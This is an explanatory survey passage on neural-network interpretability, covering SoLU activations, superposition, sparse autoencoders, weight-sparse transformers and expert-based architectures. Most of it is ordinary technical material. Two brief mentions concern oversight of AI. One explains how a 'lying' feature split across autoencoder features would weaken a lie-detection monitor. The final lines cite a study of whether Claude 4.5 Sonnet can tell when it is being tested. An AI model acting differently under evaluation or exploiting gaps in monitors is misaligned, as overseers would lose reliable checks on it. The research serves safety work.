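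| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 | Single token: F1 | Exact sequence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Fifth | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Sixth | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

These averages cover all the neurons in each layer, so they support part of the depth pattern without relying on hand-picked examples. The current token predicts the activity of early neurons much better than that of later ones. The single-token score does not recover in the last layer, although we might expect it to if that layer contained many neurons like the one for "st". The exact-sequence score rises there, so some of the layer's neurons may respond to fixed phrases. A six-layer model may also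 be too shallow to show the full pattern.

The scores are weak evidence of whether SoLU neurons have one meaning, because every text was among the 20 that activated its neuron most strongly. The cutoff at half the maximum also excludes more of a neuron's weaker responses in a SoLU model, because SoLU shrinks them more than GELU does.

Even so, some neurons clearly responded to unrelated things. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English phrase "a fun, over the top". Searching the graphs also turned up a neuron that responds to almost any token in a repeated sequence, and 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs. *Neuron to Graph* did not test an ordinary model, so it can't show whether SoLU made any of these neurons easier to describe.

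### SoLU in toy models

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a comparison of SoLU with another activation function in a large language model. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues rely on the original paper for their account of SoLU's effects. The comparisons done outside Anthropic are small, informal experiments with the toy network that compresses features into fewer dimensions and restores them.

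In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, an online report from 2023, Lad and Kostolansky replaced the network's ReLU with five other functions, including GELU and SoLU. With ten features and five dimensions, GELU networks usually stored no more than two features per dimension, with one dominating. SoLU networks used superposition for every feature, regardless of how common the features were. Lad and Kostolansky suggest that SoLU forces the outputs to be sparse, which does not suit a task that requires restoring many independent values.

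SoLU fits this task badly. To restore one feature with a value of 0.5 while the other nine inputs are zero, it needs an input of about 1.5. To restore all ten features at 0.5, it needs an input of 5 for each, because each gets only a tenth of the softmax. The correct input for one feature therefore depends on which others are present, and overlapping directions are one way to supply that information.

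In a larger version with 200 features and 20 dimensions, the report gives nearly 20 features per dimension for SoLU when features were rare. The actual ratio is only ten, so this figure cannot be a literal count. The measure may give extra weight to features with long vectors, and SoLU encourages long vectors because it needs large inputs.

Two later hobby projects by one person repeated the experiment with over 20 activation functions and got conflicting results. In one, SoLU produced less superposition than ReLU once features were rare, though with many more weak overlaps between features. In the other, SoLU was among the functions with the most superposition. Their author suspected this was because the models lacked LayerNorm. But in language models, LayerNorm seems to allow superposition despite SoLU, so leaving it out should have reduced superposition.

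The extra superposition more likely comes from where SoLU was placed in the network. All of these experiments applied it to the restored features at the output, so the features competed with one another there. In a transformer, SoLU acts on the hidden neurons, but this toy network's hidden layer has no activation function. These results therefore provide very little evidence about how SoLU affects neurons. A more relevant test would use the absolute-value task, which has hidden neurons, and compare ReLU with SoLU, both with and without a LayerNorm.

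## Why sparse activations alone do not give single-meaning neurons

SoLU makes activations sparser but leaves many neurons slightly active. Anthropic's team later trained models with much sparser activations, and by October 2023 the results had convinced them to give up on changing the architecture. They had expected a model without superposition to predict text much worse than an ordinary one, but to be very useful for research because its neurons would be easy to analyse. Bricken and colleagues report that removing superposition did not make the neurons easy to analyse.

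The team had changed direction before it announced this. *Toy Models of Superposition* had listed three options: train a model without superposition, extract features from an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) says the team was by then concentrating on the second, after quick experiments had suggested that superposition would not be easy to solve.

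### One active neuron at a time

In the most extreme of the new models, only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition within the layer, because when a neuron that responds to several features is active, no other neuron is active to indicate which feature is present. Yet individual neurons still responded to several features.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a layer that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

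If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, and the loss is zero. When the neuron is off, three tokens are equally likely, so the loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The neuron is off three quarters of the time, so the average loss is (3/4)·ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, so the average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore gives better predictions than the clean one.

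The same calculation works for a neuron that is on for k of n features:

L(k) = (k/n)·ln k + ((n − k)/n)·ln(n − k)

The loss is lowest when the neuron divides the features evenly. With 100 features, it is 4.55 for k = 1 and 3.91 for k = 50. Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 100, or 4.61, so the neuron lowers it by only 0.06 when k = 1, compared with 0.69 when k = 50. The reduction is small for k = 1 because the neuron is almost always off and so gives the rest of the model very little information.

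If some features are more common than others, the best neuron represents however many features it takes to be on about half the time. A feature present in half of all text could therefore have its own neuron. But most features are rare, and a neuron that represents only one of them will nearly always be off.

In this example, it makes no difference which features share the neuron. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to divide 100 features into two equal groups, and all of them give the same loss. But real features often predict some of the same tokens, and then the grouping matters. Suppose A and B are each followed by "was" or "had" with equal probability, while C and D are each followed by "of" or "for". A neuron for A and B gives a loss of 0.69, a neuron for A alone gives 1.17, and a neuron for A and C gives 1.39, which is no better than having no neuron. Training should then group features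 that predict similar tokens, and a neuron whose inputs look mixed might have a single, sensible effect on the output.

### Squared error

The result depends on the loss function. Suppose the model instead had to output a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for each of the others, and training minimised the squared error. If k tokens are equally likely, the best output for each is 1/k, and the error is

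(1 − 1/k)² + (k − 1)/k² = 1 − 1/k

A neuron for A alone then gives an average error of (3/4)·(2/3) = 1/2. A neuron for A and B also gives 1/2. With n features, the error is (n − 2)/n however the neuron divides them, so training does not favor a mixed neuron. If errors on A's output count double, the neuron for A alone has the lower loss, 0.5 compared with 0.625.

Squared error and cross-entropy penalize uncertainty among many tokens differently. When the number of possible tokens rises from 2 to 99, squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.99, but cross-entropy rises from 0.69 to 4.60. Cross-entropy therefore rewards a neuron for narrowing down a long list even if it never identifies one feature with certainty. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, because language models train with cross-entropy. They instead used sparse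 autoencoders, which train with squared error, so this objection does not apply.

### Adding neurons

With one neuron and four features, some features cannot have their own neuron. A layer of m neurons in which at most one is active at a time has m + 1 possible states, including the one with every neuron off, and training has to divide the features among them. The table extends the calculation to such layers for 100 features.

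| Neurons | Loss if each neuron has one feature | Lowest possible loss | Clean neurons at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55 | 3.91 | 0 |
| 9 | 4.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 49 | 2.01 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 81 or 82 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

With 49 neurons, the loss is lowest when every neuron represents two features. With 90, it is lowest when most neurons represent only one, and with 99, when all of them do. Mixing features therefore lowers the loss only when there are too few neurons, as is also true of superposition.

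A language model layer that allows only one active neuron at a time is unlikely to have enough neurons, because features occur together. A word can be French, plural and part of a quotation at the same time. Ten yes-or-no features that vary independently have 1,024 combinations, and the layer would need a separate state for each one to keep all the information. If several neurons can be active at once, they can represent different features, but the layer can then also use superposition. Even with enough neurons, features can end up sharing one by accident, as in Lecomte and colleagues' experiments.

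### Graded activations

A real neuron's activation can take many values, which makes mixing features more useful. In an example by Chen and Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a neuron's activation x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The model gives the corresponding tokens scores of x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. The table shows these scores and the probabilities after the final softmax.

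| Feature present | x | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0, −3) | (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) |
| B | 2 | (2, 3, 2) | (0.21, 0.58, 0.21) |
| C | 3 | (3, 6, 7) | (0.01, 0.27, 0.72) |

The correct token is the most likely one in each row. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises its probability above 99.9 percent. A single neuron could distinguish any number of features in this way if its activations were precise enough. In the four-feature example, such a neuron could bring the loss close to zero, compared with 0.82 for a clean neuron.

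In a one-layer model trained to have sparse activations, Anthropic's team found a neuron that was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the "m" in "diplomacy". No other neuron was active to distinguish the two. The model predicted words such as "was" and "said" when the activation was weak, and "acy" when it was strong.

To get this result, the team had replaced the residual stream with the MLP layer's output instead of adding the output to it. This stopped information from bypassing the layer and severely limited performance. An earlier sparse model had kept the residual stream and used mixed neurons differently. One of its neurons responded to "it's", to "and/" and to "many of" or "some of". No other neuron distinguished the three cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each.

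A single neuron could help predict different words in different contexts because the residual stream also carries information about the current token. As an invented example, suppose the neuron raises the scores of "not" and "them" by 4 each. After "it's", the residual stream alone gives "not" a score of 0, "them" −4 and some third word 2. Adding the neuron's effect gives 4, 0 and 2, so "not" has a probability of 87 percent. After "many of", the residual stream could instead give "them" 0 and "not" −4, and the same neuron would then make "them" the likely word. Anthropic describes such a neuron as in superposition with the residual stream. This is harder to study than superposition among neurons because the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis.

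These are preliminary findings about two neurons, and the note does not estimate how common such neurons are. Separating features by activation size is also fragile, because a pronoun that activated the neuron too strongly would look like the "m" in "diplomacy". *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites the finding as a case where features are not directions, but argues from the success of simple linear probes that networks represent a lot of information as directions.

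SoLU's added LayerNorm would also make it harder to separate features by activation size. If only one neuron in a layer is active, LayerNorm passes almost the same output to later layers whether the activation is 2 or 4.

### Toy models with cleaner neurons

Some toy models can have much cleaner neurons without performing worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained a network, usually with 1,024 ReLU neurons, to recover 512 features compressed into 64 dimensions, with about eight features present at a time. They called a neuron monosemantic if its response to one feature made up more than 99.9 percent of its total response to all the features, when each feature was tested alone.

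Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 508 of the 512 features had at least one monosemantic neuron, and the other four had neurons that came close. These neurons had negative biases, which filtered out interference.

The researchers therefore started training with biases of about −1. At first this turned every neuron off and the network couldn't learn, so they gradually moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate. Networks trained this way had mostly monosemantic neurons at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. The method also worked with GELU. With SoLU, the networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped without a clear result.

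About 65 mixed neurons remained in each network, close to the number of dimensions in the compressed input. Together they raised each output slightly in proportion to its input, which accounted for the chance that a weak signal was real. These neurons are not monosemantic, but we can understand what they do as a group.

Starting from negative biases made no difference to the loss in layers with 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly with 256 to 512, and lowered it with more than 512. Larger layers also had more monosemantic neurons, but they needed more computation. Removing some of the connections to reduce that computation made the loss much worse.

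These results don't contradict the cross-entropy argument, because the networks were trained with squared error, and the largest had more neurons than features. Starting with negative biases also didn't reliably produce monosemantic neurons. On a harder task, computing absolute values, it worked only if the biases shrank slowly or the learning rate was high. When about 128 features were present at a time, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Still, the experiments show that the same architecture can reach the same loss with monosemantic or polysemantic neurons, depending on how training starts.

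### Training against monosemantic neurons

If mixed neurons help a model predict text, discouraging clean ones might improve it further. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They measured how monosemantic a neuron was with the score

(z − z̄)² / S²

where z is the neuron's current activation, z̄ is its average and S² is its variance. They then discouraged the highest-scoring neurons while fine-tuning existing models. BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 after they tuned the method's settings.

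In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to training from scratch. They trained Pythia models for a tenth of the usual number of steps, penalizing the highest-scoring 2 percent of activations in two middle layers. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent, without and with the penalty, when given no worked examples.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
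|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 17.1 → 18.8 | 58.9 → 59.6 | 64.3 → 65.1 | 38.8 → 38.1 |
| 410 million | 18.5 → 20.3 | 63.8 → 64.0 | 74.0 → 74.7 | 45.5 → 44.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 22.5 → 23.0 | 67.7 → 68.0 | 79.1 → 81.5 | 52.2 → 50.4 |

The penalty raised scores on three of the tests and lowered them on the fourth, but the changes are too small to show much. On ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing, since most questions have four options. The largest gain, 2.4 points on SciQ, has a margin of error of about 3.5 points if we treat the two results as independent samples of 1,000 questions. In the 410-million-parameter model, ordinary dropout raised scores on the first three tests by as much on average as the penalty did. Results were also uneven on two broader collections of tests, MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, and the researchers declined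 to attribute the gains there to their method.

It is also unclear whether the penalty targeted monosemantic neurons. The score measures how unusual an activation is, not how many meanings a neuron has. A neuron that outputs 1 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest scores 99 whenever it is active, whether that 1 percent is all Korean or half Korean and half HTTP requests. A single-meaning neuron for a feature present in 20 percent of inputs would score only 4. The researchers checked that neurons known to respond to a particular feature score highly on it, but this does not rule out high scores for mixed neurons. They also applied the penalty to the output of whole transformer blocks, so it acted on coordinates of the residual stream instead of MLP neurons.

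Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how monosemantic neurons were using weights and biases, and found no consistent relationship with model size. They then fine-tuned Llama models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, adding a penalty that made activations less correlated. The penalty improved results in all nine comparisons with the same fine-tuning without it. In one test of avoiding toxic text, it raised Llama 2 7B's share of acceptable responses from 44 to 56 percent.

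Their measure of the effect on Llama also has a weakness. It compares activations from different inputs by cosine similarity, which doesn't change when all the activations are rotated together. Such a rotation can turn neurons with one meaning into neurons with several, yet the measure would be the same for both. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes whether to encourage monosemantic neurons as an open question. Neither set of experiments measured the number of meanings per neuron well enough to answer it.

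### Cleaner neurons without a fully clean model

The cross-entropy argument shows that training can favour some mixed neurons even when superposition is impossible, so sparse activations alone can't guarantee that every neuron has one meaning. It doesn't show that architecture cannot help, or how many neurons must be mixed. In the example with 100 features and 90 neurons, over 80 neurons have one meaning at the lowest loss.

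A layer in which only some neurons have a single meaning could still be much easier to study, especially if researchers could identify the mixed neurons and work out their role, as Jermyn and colleagues did. But making activations ever sparser may not produce such a layer. Chen and Olah worried mainly that strong pressure towards sparsity replaces superposition with something harder to analyse, such as a neuron whose meaning depends on the residual stream or on the exact size of its activation. A moderately sparse model might then be easier to interpret than an extremely sparse one, although nobody appears to have measured how much sparsity works best.

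Other researchers have kept looking for architectures that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for example, restricts the connections between neurons, whereas SoLU restricts their activations.

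## What replaced SoLU

After giving up on sparse architectures, Bricken and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate its mixed activations. Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for finding features, though some researchers have since tried to split neurons without them. Others went back to changing the architecture, using different restrictions than SoLU did. The LayerNorm added after SoLU could bring back the features that SoLU suppressed, and a researcher could easily miss them there. Each of the newer methods might also leave a place where mixed features can remain.

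### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the vector x of a layer's activations on one token and computes an activation for every feature in a large learned set:

fᵢ = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ of length 1 and tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ·dᵢ

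Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by the constant λ, that encourages sparsity. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with one feature per neuron could reconstruct x perfectly by copying every neuron, without separating the concepts that share a neuron.

The penalty also makes it possible to look for more features than there are neurons. The layer in the earlier example has two neurons and features along (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). Activations of (4, 5) could be 1·(2, 1) + 2·(1, 2) or 3·(1, 1) + 1·(1, 2). If we rescale the directions to length 1, the feature activations total 6.71 in the first sum and 6.48 in the second. The penalty favours the second sum because its total is smaller, even if the model represented the first. An autoencoder can therefore resolve the ambiguity,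 but only under the assumption that the model's features are sparse.

Fixing the length of each direction dᵢ prevents training from halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. SoLU had a similar loophole because LayerNorm could enlarge whatever SoLU had shrunk.

Bricken and colleagues also tried several classic methods for finding sparse sums. They chose the autoencoder partly because it could learn from billions of examples and partly because they worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model could not read. Its encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the two should be about equally good at reading features.

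"Towards Monosemanticity" trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. The autoencoders learned sets of 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one set of 4,096 most closely. A blinded rater gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14 and the median activation interval for learned features 12. This gap is far larger than the one between ordinary and SoLU neurons, and the test was stricter. But the result comes from one tiny model, and Ye and colleagues found almost no difference between 50 neurons and 50 learned features in Gemma-2-2B.

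### What an autoencoder misses

The sparsity penalty removes weak features. Suppose a feature with strength s overlaps with no other. Its best activation f minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 4 becomes 3.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero. The weak feature is then part of the reconstruction error, x − x̂, and the language model can still use it. This resembles what happened with SoLU, because a researcher who reads only the learned features will miss the weak one. But here the researcher can calculate this error and measure how much the model's predictions worsen when x̂ replaces x.

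The penalty can also merge features that occur together. Suppose a model has one direction for French text and a perpendicular one for the word "pourrait", and both have a strength of 1 whenever the word appears. Two separate features would have activations totaling 2, while one feature along the combined direction would need an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore tends to produce a "French pourrait" feature and leave the general French feature inactive on that word. This is called absorption, and it means that anyone using the general feature to detect French would miss the word. With enough spare features, the same reduction in total activation could apply to every kind of French text, and the general feature could split into many narrow ones.

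Barez and colleagues list further faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and feature sets that change when the autoencoder is retrained from different random weights. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, describes the disappointment that followed. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

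According to the same guide, attempts to use learned features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. An ordinary linear probe has the advantage of training on labelled examples of what the researcher wants to detect. It also takes x itself as input, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If "lying" has split into ten equally common learned features, a monitor that tracks one of them will catch about a tenth of the cases. Autoencoders remain useful for finding features that nobody has thought of in advance, such as the Arabic and Hebrew features that Bricken and colleagues could not find by examining neurons.

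### Splitting a neuron exactly

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides a neuron into several subunits that always add up to the original, so there is no reconstruction error. The method assumes that different meanings reach a neuron by different routes. It collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. It then groups inputs with similar contributions and gives each group a subunit with its own share of the incoming weights.

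Suppose a neuron in an image model receives weights of 2, 2 and 1 from three earlier units. Pictures of dogs give those units activations of (3, 0, 1), so their contributions are (6, 0, 1). Pictures of oceans give activations of (0, 3, 1) and contributions of (0, 6, 1). The dog subunit gets all of the first weight, the ocean subunit gets all of the second, and they split the third equally, so their weights are (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). On a dog picture, the subunits give 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to 7, the same as the original neuron.

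Exact addition ensures that nothing is lost, but a subunit can still mix several features. Suppose pictures of violins give the earlier units activations of (1, 1, 0), so the neuron receives 4. This is too weak for violins to appear among the strongest examples, so they get no subunit of their own, and each of the other two subunits receives 2 from them. A person who judged the subunits by their strongest examples would not notice this mixing, just as the SoLU raters could not.

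Bağcı and colleagues report that on several vision models, including DINOv2, their subunits are at least as clean as those of the best earlier methods. They also used subunits to steer LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. It is unclear whether the method would work as well on a language model's MLP neurons, which read from the residual stream. The architecture leaves that stream's coordinates arbitrary, so two meanings need not arrive through different coordinates.

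A language model's vocabulary offers another set of clues. As with the base64 neuron, researchers can multiply a neuron's outgoing weights by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. If a neuron promotes both French verbs and chemical terms, they could try to write its weight vector as a sum of two vectors, one promoting each group. This method needs no sample of text, so it avoids the problem of choosing examples. But it should work best in late layers, where neurons affect the next token most directly, and it can find only meanings that lead the neuron to promote particular tokens.

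### Were the neurons mixed in the first place?

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, now thinks researchers misread the original evidence. In his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026), he argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that quotes the essay at length, gives his preliminary estimates for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A pole appears to be either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations.

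His best example is the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results are good tests of the new label because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars".

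The overall percentages are harder to judge. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7 percent he could interpret in 2023. Sampling error accounts for only about 4 points of the difference, but he used much better tools the second time, and *I Can See Everything* warns that the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

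Much also depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy" and, as it developed, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and treats the later triggers as extensions of one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds this definition too loose and says several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Counting poles separately is also generous, since a neuron with chemical terms on its positive side and French words on its negative side could count as two clean poles.

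Even if the main meanings are right, the weak activations still need explaining, and SoLU's hidden features would be found there. Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, because neurons may do something different in combination.

### Sparse weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, restricts the connections between neurons and the residual stream, whereas SoLU restricts activations. After every update in training, the researchers keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep the same share of every matrix and lower that share gradually during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The researchers also keep only one in four activations,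 which is a milder restriction.

A feature that occupies ten coordinates of the residual stream and is read by ten neurons may need 100 nonzero weights, while a feature on one coordinate read by one neuron needs only one. When the number of nonzero weights is limited, training should favour the second arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had thought weight sparsity was a poor fit for transformers because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Gao's limit creates a privileged basis, because rotating the residual stream would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones and put the model over the limit.

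The researchers trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could still do it when all other units were fixed at their average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss on Python code. Disabling only the few units in a circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

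The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark, while another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string began and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the whole model, including the nine that the circuit uses, so it might be possible to trace the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

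Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. This happened in both the full sparse model and similarly capable dense models. Correctly predicting this unexpected failure is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible label would be.

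LayerNorm's rescaling undid SoLU's restriction, but rescaling cannot undo this one, because zero times any number is zero. Still, Gao and colleagues found that only some of the units in their circuits had exactly one meaning across all the training text. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Some units also carry information in the size of their activation, as the bracket signal does, so knowing when such a unit is active does not fully explain it. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of units may always benefit a model, or that their models, with thousands of neurons per layer, were too narrow.

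*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. The restriction to nonzero weights matters because a zero weight does nothing and could be counted as explained. If 999 in 1,000 weights were zero, a model that nobody understands would then score 99.9 percent.

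A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, a much larger penalty than SoLU's. Without its LayerNorm, a SoLU model performed like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. For a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a weight-sparse model easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Making models larger improves both, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable models, and hope instead to build a series of understandable models up to the level of GPT-3.

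The researchers also tried using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with small networks that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment on colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. The translation is approximate, so the sparse model could lack a feature that the dense model has.

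### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models already use a form of sparsity to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether this sparsity makes neurons less polysemantic.

They used sparse probes, as Gurnee and colleagues had, on 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. For mixture-of-experts models, they trained each expert's probes only on tokens the router had sent to that expert. They trained probes that used 1 to 64 neurons on every layer and every expert, and reported the best result for each concept.

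Probes on experts did better than probes on dense layers, and the gap was widest when the probe used only one neuron. Single expert neurons often reached nearly the highest possible F1 score, while single neurons in dense models often did poorly. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a sixteenth. It also appeared when OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but only 1 billion active, was compared with the dense OLMo-7B, so a larger total parameter count cannot explain the whole difference.

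Choosing the best expert could exaggerate it, however. If a router sends each expert a sixteenth of the tokens, an average expert receives about 312 of the 5,000, and about 78 of those are held back for testing. Suppose a model has 4,000 experts, and every one-neuron probe has a true accuracy of 80 percent. The best probe would still score about 95 percent on its 78 test tokens by luck alone. A dense model would gain little from luck, because it has only a few dozen layers to choose from and far more test tokens for each. Models with sparser routing usually have more experts and fewer tokens for each, so luck could make them look even cleaner. This matters only if Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert by its score on the test tokens. Choosing it on a separate set of tokens would avoid the problem.

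A good one-neuron probe shows only that the neuron separates a concept from the other tokens in the test. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words did this almost perfectly but also responded to many unrelated phrases. Cammarata audited what neurons respond to in general and found roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models.

Some of a neuron's meaning may also move into the router. If a router sends only Go code to one expert, a neuron there that detects the word "return" in effect detects "return" in Go, but this can't be seen from the neuron's weights alone. Herbst and colleagues accept the router's role and propose treating a whole expert as the unit to explain. They had a language model label hundreds of experts and found that many have narrow functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Such labels help locate the relevant part of a model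 but don't explain the computation inside the expert.

### Experts with one neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function. In his layer, called sgatlin, a separate gating network scores a large pool of neurons and selects eight. If z is the layer's input, and neuron i has incoming weights vᵢ, outgoing weights uᵢ and gate gᵢ, the output is

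Σᵢ gᵢ·(vᵢ·z)·uᵢ

with the sum taken over the eight selected neurons. A full layer adds up several such groups. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1 percent of the layer's weights.

Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so the gating network computes two short lists of scores and assigns each neuron a pair of scores, one from each list. Two lists of 100 scores are enough for 10,000 neurons. Once the gates are set, the layer multiplies z by a small matrix, so its effect on a given token is easy to calculate.

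Unlike weight sparsity, this design does not seem to hurt performance. Schug compared models with up to 4 billion parameters that had used the same amount of computation in training, at four different budgets. Models with sgatlin predicted text better than those with dense layers and about as well as or better than other mixtures of experts. Adding an activation function to the neurons made a model with 1.2 billion parameters worse:

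| Neurons in the layer | Test perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No activation function | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug compared the sets of neurons that the gating network selected for different words, taking account of the size of each gate. Similar words tended to get similar sets. The set for "dog" was close to those for other animals, and the set for "Max" to those for other names. After the second layer, names and pronouns used similar sets, which suggests that the sets reflect a word's role as well as its spelling. For "wore", though, even the nearest sets were far away and belonged to words with no obvious connection to it.

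All of this concerns sets of neurons, and Schug did not rate neurons individually. The selection is much stricter than SoLU's, because an unselected neuron contributes exactly zero and no later rescaling can restore it. But there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight neurons from 1,000, so a model could use each neuron in many different sets and represent meaning by the combination, as with the three Pythia neurons for "social security". The sets would then look orderly even if every neuron in them were polysemantic.

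### Away from complete explanation

SoLU, sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse models all belong to an ambitious programme to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour. Arora and colleagues have shown that ordinary neurons can serve as those parts when the aim is to find small circuits. Meanwhile, though, two of the largest research groups have moved away from the programme.

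In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and that it now measured progress by experiment. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, begins with a study that influenced it, in which Anthropic examined whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet could tell when it was being tested.

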